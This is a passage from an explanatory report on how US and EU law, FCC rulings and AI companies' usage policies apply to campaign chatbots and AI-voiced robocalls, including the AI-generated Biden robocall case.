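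Scale also makes dishonesty harder to notice. Anyone can read a leaflet and complain about it, but a candidate's chatbot could promise lower taxes to one voter and more spending to another without either finding out. A campaign that holds conversations with millions of people should publish its instructions to the AI and let independent researchers read a sample of the conversations, with names removed. Rivals have always been able to read each other's leaflets and watch each other's ads, so campaigns will have a weak case when they object that disclosure helps rivals copy them.

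## What do the law and company rules require?

American federal and state laws forbid particular acts, but none bans manipulating voters as such. Most of these laws are much older than chatbots, and a sender has to obey them whether a person or a program writes the message.

### Paying, threatening and misleading voters

*Section 10307* of title 52 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to pay or offer to pay someone for registering or voting. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and five years in prison. Alliance for Justice's *Can Nonprofits Provide Incentives to Individuals to Register to Vote* (2018) explains that the ban applies to everyone, including charities, whenever a federal candidate is on the ballot. A separate section, *Expenditures to influence voting* (2021), also forbids paying people not to vote.

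Payment includes anything with a monetary value, so an AI company could not give users a free month of its paid service for voting in a midterm. Free rides to the polls are legal because they make voting easier and do not reward it. Payments for related acts are harder to classify. Votebeat (2024) reported that experts disagreed about a company's offer to pay people who made a plan to vote and posted insults about Donald Trump. It also described Elon Musk's offer to pay people $47 for each swing-state voter they recruited to sign a petition. It would be similarly unclear whether a chatbot could pay people to finish a voting plan.

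Section 10307 also forbids intimidating, threatening or coercing people for voting, trying to vote or helping others to vote. Michigan's Neighbors letter pressured people who did not vote, so this wording may not clearly cover it.

Many states ban lying about when or how to vote, but no federal criminal statute specifically does, so federal prosecutors have had to use broader laws. In 2016 Douglass Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 of conspiring to violate people's rights, but an appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. The need to prove a conspiracy leaves a serious gap, since one person with a chatbot can mislead thousands of people without help.

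### The New Hampshire robocall

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters got a call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to stay home and "save" their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls. He was accused of hiring a magician to create the recording (Connecticut Public, 2024).

The authorities knew who was responsible, and Kramer admitted it, but they still had trouble punishing him:

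- In May 2024 the FCC (2024), the federal agency that regulates phone calls, proposed a $6 million fine, which it imposed that September. The fine was for spoofing, or falsifying the caller ID, and not for using an AI voice.
- In June 2025 a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. Kramer had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary.
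- In November 2025 a federal court ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters, in a lawsuit that the League of Women Voters had helped bring. Kramer never appeared, so the voters won by default and the court did not hear his side of the argument.

Kramer told reporters he would not pay the voters, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the calls, did agree to pay the FCC $1 million.

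### What the FCC decided about AI voices

The FCC issued a ruling on AI-generated voices in robocalls within three weeks of the calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice," and *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) confirmed that an AI-generated voice is artificial because no person is speaking. A caller who uses one therefore needs the recipient's prior consent, unless the call is for an emergency or falls under an exemption.

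Under the FCC's ruling, a campaign can still use an AI voice to call people who have agreed to such calls. The FCC's own news release made this unclear with the headline "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal," and Wisconsin Public Radio later described the decision in similar terms. However, a campaign can't argue that its AI is fluent enough to count as a live caller, because the ruling rejects any such exception.

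The table combines the ruling with two guides to the rules, the FCC's *Political Campaign Robocalls and Robotexts Rules* and Venable's *New FCC Robocall Rules for Nonprofit and Political Calls* (2023).

| Type of contact | Does a campaign need prior consent? |
|---|---|
| AI-voiced call to a cellphone | Yes |
| AI-voiced call to a home landline | Not for the first three calls in 30 days |
| Autodialed text | Yes |
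| Text sent manually | No |
| AI that answers when a voter calls | No |

The million AI-voiced calls estimated earlier would therefore be illegal unless most recipients had landlines or had agreed to be called. A hotline that uses AI to tell callers where to vote does not need their consent, because the consent rules apply only to calls the organization makes.

Callers who use AI must identify who is responsible for the call, but the 2024 ruling did not require them to disclose that they are using AI. That September, the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed requiring that disclosure at the start of each call.

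Some campaigners want looser rules. In 2026 the conservative group Club for Growth asked the FCC to let political callers use AI or recorded voices in calls to cellphones without the recipient's consent, with limits on the number of calls and a way to opt out. ABC News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reported the group's argument that the current rules dampen free speech and that the change would help political groups reach voters in more languages. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat among the three commissioners, predicted "a tsunami of robocalls and misinformation." The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) listed the request as pending on October 20, two weeks before the midterms.

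### Text conversations

Text messages fall largely outside these rules. The Supreme Court decided in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator. Campaigns text people from voter lists, so most of their systems probably do not count as autodialers. Using AI to write the messages does not change this. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) points out that the FCC's ruling on AI voices does not require consent for AI-generated text.

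A voter who has consented to robocalls or autodialed texts can withdraw that consent in any reasonable way. In September 2026 the FCC circulated a draft order, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), that would let callers choose one method and accept no others. Businesses had complained that they often had to process unusual requests by hand. That complaint does little to justify the restriction for a campaign whose chatbot can already understand such requests.

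### Does a chatbot have to disclose that it is one?

The California and North Dakota laws most relevant to chatbots are narrower than NPR reported. NPR said that a campaign's first message in either state must tell people they are talking to a virtual assistant.

California's Business and Professions Code section 17941 prohibits using a bot online to influence a vote if the person using it intends to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. An undisclosed chatbot with a human name would probably not violate this rule if it gave only accurate information about a candidate. A person who discloses the bot is not liable under the section.

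It is also unclear whether the law covers text messages. The *2024 California Code* (2024) defines a bot as an "automated online account" and limits "online" to public-facing websites and applications. Its definitions don't mention texting. Nonpartisan reminders are even less likely to break the law, and Schwartz (2019) concluded that bots designed for public service were largely unaffected.

California legislators tried to pass a broader rule. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have required a bot to identify itself when it first communicates with someone and to answer truthfully if asked whether it is human. Each violation would have carried a $1,000 penalty, even without intent to deceive. A committee held the bill in August 2025, which stopped it from advancing.

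North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1167* (2025) requires the disclaimer "THIS CONTENT GENERATED BY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE" on political content that uses AI to "visually or audibly impersonate a human." It has been in force since August 1, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Mandating disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence in political communications*. The law exempts content that uses AI only to generate text, so a chatbot that imitates a candidate's writing probably doesn't need the disclaimer, although an imitation of the candidate's voice does.

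New Jersey's proposal would cover texting more clearly. It would require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election-related information, but it was not yet in force when NPR described it in the summer of 2026. Because the requirement is based on the information provided, it could apply to honest chatbots as well as deceptive ones, though the burden would be small if the sender only had to add a short sentence.

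### The European Union

The EU regulates manipulation more directly. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if all of the following are true:

- The technique materially distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
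- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- It causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The distortion can be either the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by saying that its software discovered the technique on its own. The harm condition makes the ban much narrower than most philosophers' definitions of manipulation. A chatbot that made people miss an election by giving them a false date might meet that condition, but one that flattered a citizen into voting for a candidate she already liked probably would not. Article 5 also forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, but it does not mention loneliness.

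The Act separately classifies AI systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence the outcome of an election or people's voting behavior. These systems are legal, but they must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for campaign logistics, are exempt. The requirements were supposed to begin on August 2, 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027.

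A nonpartisan reminder could count as high-risk because deciding whether to vote is arguably part of "voting behaviour." The Act has an exception for systems that perform a narrow procedural task, which might cover a bot that only tells people where their polling place is. The exception would be harder to apply to a chatbot that urged people to vote and helped them make a plan. It does not apply to systems that profile individuals.

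Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is already obvious. The rule is not limited to elections, so it covers both partisan and nonpartisan chatbots.

A second law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and identify who paid for them. Online advertisers may not profile people by their political opinions, even with consent. They may use other personal data for targeting only if the person has explicitly agreed. A platform that targeted a reminder at one candidate's likely supporters would probably break these rules if the reminder counted as political advertising.

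The regulation exempts official messages that only explain how to take part in an election. It has no such exemption for reminders from charities, and its definition of political advertising includes messages designed to influence voting behavior. Whether a charity's reminder counts as political advertising may depend on its wording and whether the charity paid to distribute it.

Companies have gone further than the law requires. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising in the EU in the fall of 2025. Meta's advertising rules treat "get out the vote" campaigns as advertising about elections, so a nonpartisan group can be unable to buy ads reminding people to vote, even if it is willing to label them.

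### What AI companies allow

Company policies can be stricter than American law, and the differences between them matter to anyone building a campaign chatbot.

**OpenAI** has the broadest restriction. Its usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, election interference, impersonation and "demobilization," which means discouraging people from taking part. Even a chatbot that argued honestly for a candidate would break the rules. A nonpartisan reminder would not normally count as campaigning, but this could be hard to judge if the sender chose recipients by party.

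**Anthropic** narrowed its restrictions on campaign content in September 2025. It now prohibits political uses that are deceptive, disrupt democratic processes, or involve targeting voters. It also requires public-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, a stronger duty than California's law imposes. The ban on targeting could restrict selective mobilization even if every message were true.

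Google's generative AI policy, updated in December 2024, has no general ban on campaigning. It forbids deceptive impersonation, and it forbids making misleading claims about democratic processes or passing off AI content as solely human work in order to deceive.

**Meta** has separate rules for its models and its platforms. The terms for its downloadable Llama models forbid impersonating people without permission and presenting the model's output as human-made. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta removes false information about when, where and how to vote. Since 2023, it has also barred political advertisers from using its generative AI advertising tools.

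These policies restrict customers only to the extent that the companies can enforce them. A provider can cut off an account if it notices a violation, but a campaign that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can ignore the terms without the developer finding out. A voter who receives a prohibited message also has no easy way to tell which company's model wrote it.

### What the rules miss, and what they may deter

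In most of the United States, a campaign can lawfully send people an accurate list of which of their neighbors voted. It can also ask people for a series of small commitments without explaining why, or text them when software predicts they are anxious. No federal law clearly stops a platform from reminding only one candidate's likely supporters to vote, though campaign-finance rules might require it to report the spending. Several of these practices fail the ethical tests set out earlier.

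The law restricts some useful messages more than others. An election charity can text a stranger the address of their polling place in English without consent if it doesn't use an autodialer. It needs consent to give the same information by AI voice call to a Spanish speaker who has trouble reading and owns only a cellphone. The consent rule has a good purpose, since many people hate robocalls, even accurate ones. But it regulates the method of contact, so it restricts helpful calls as well as misleading ones.

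Vague rules can deter small groups more than large campaigns. A party can pay lawyers to decide whether a reminder tool is high-risk under the AI Act, while a local tenants' association may drop the project. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting reminders that use official information, are sent regardless of party, and disclose the sender and the use of AI. They would still need to ban reminders with false dates or places, whoever sends them.

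### The free-speech objection

Opponents of stricter rules argue that political speech deserves the strongest protection the First Amendment gives. If a volunteer may appeal to regret or identity, they see no reason for the government to punish the same appeal because software wrote it. They also worry that a ban on "manipulative" messages would give officials a vague power to punish their rivals for effective campaigning. That worry is reasonable, because philosophers disagree so much about manipulation.

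American courts have often taken free-speech arguments seriously. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's fine for distributing anonymous leaflets about a school tax. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI election content. *I Smell a Bot* examines how free-speech principles might affect California's bot law.

But the objection is much weaker against narrow rules. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. In 2020, political consultants asked the Court to strike down the ban on robocalls to cellphones. The Court kept the ban and removed only an exception for calls to collect government debts. That decision makes Club for Growth's argument harder to make, though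 the FCC could still loosen the rules.

Disclosure falls somewhere in between, because it leaves a campaign free to make its argument but forces it to include words it might prefer to omit. A requirement to write "I'm an AI assistant for Chris Taylor's supporters" is easier to defend than one that makes a sender explain every persuasive technique, because the statement is short and factual and identifies who is trying to influence the voter.
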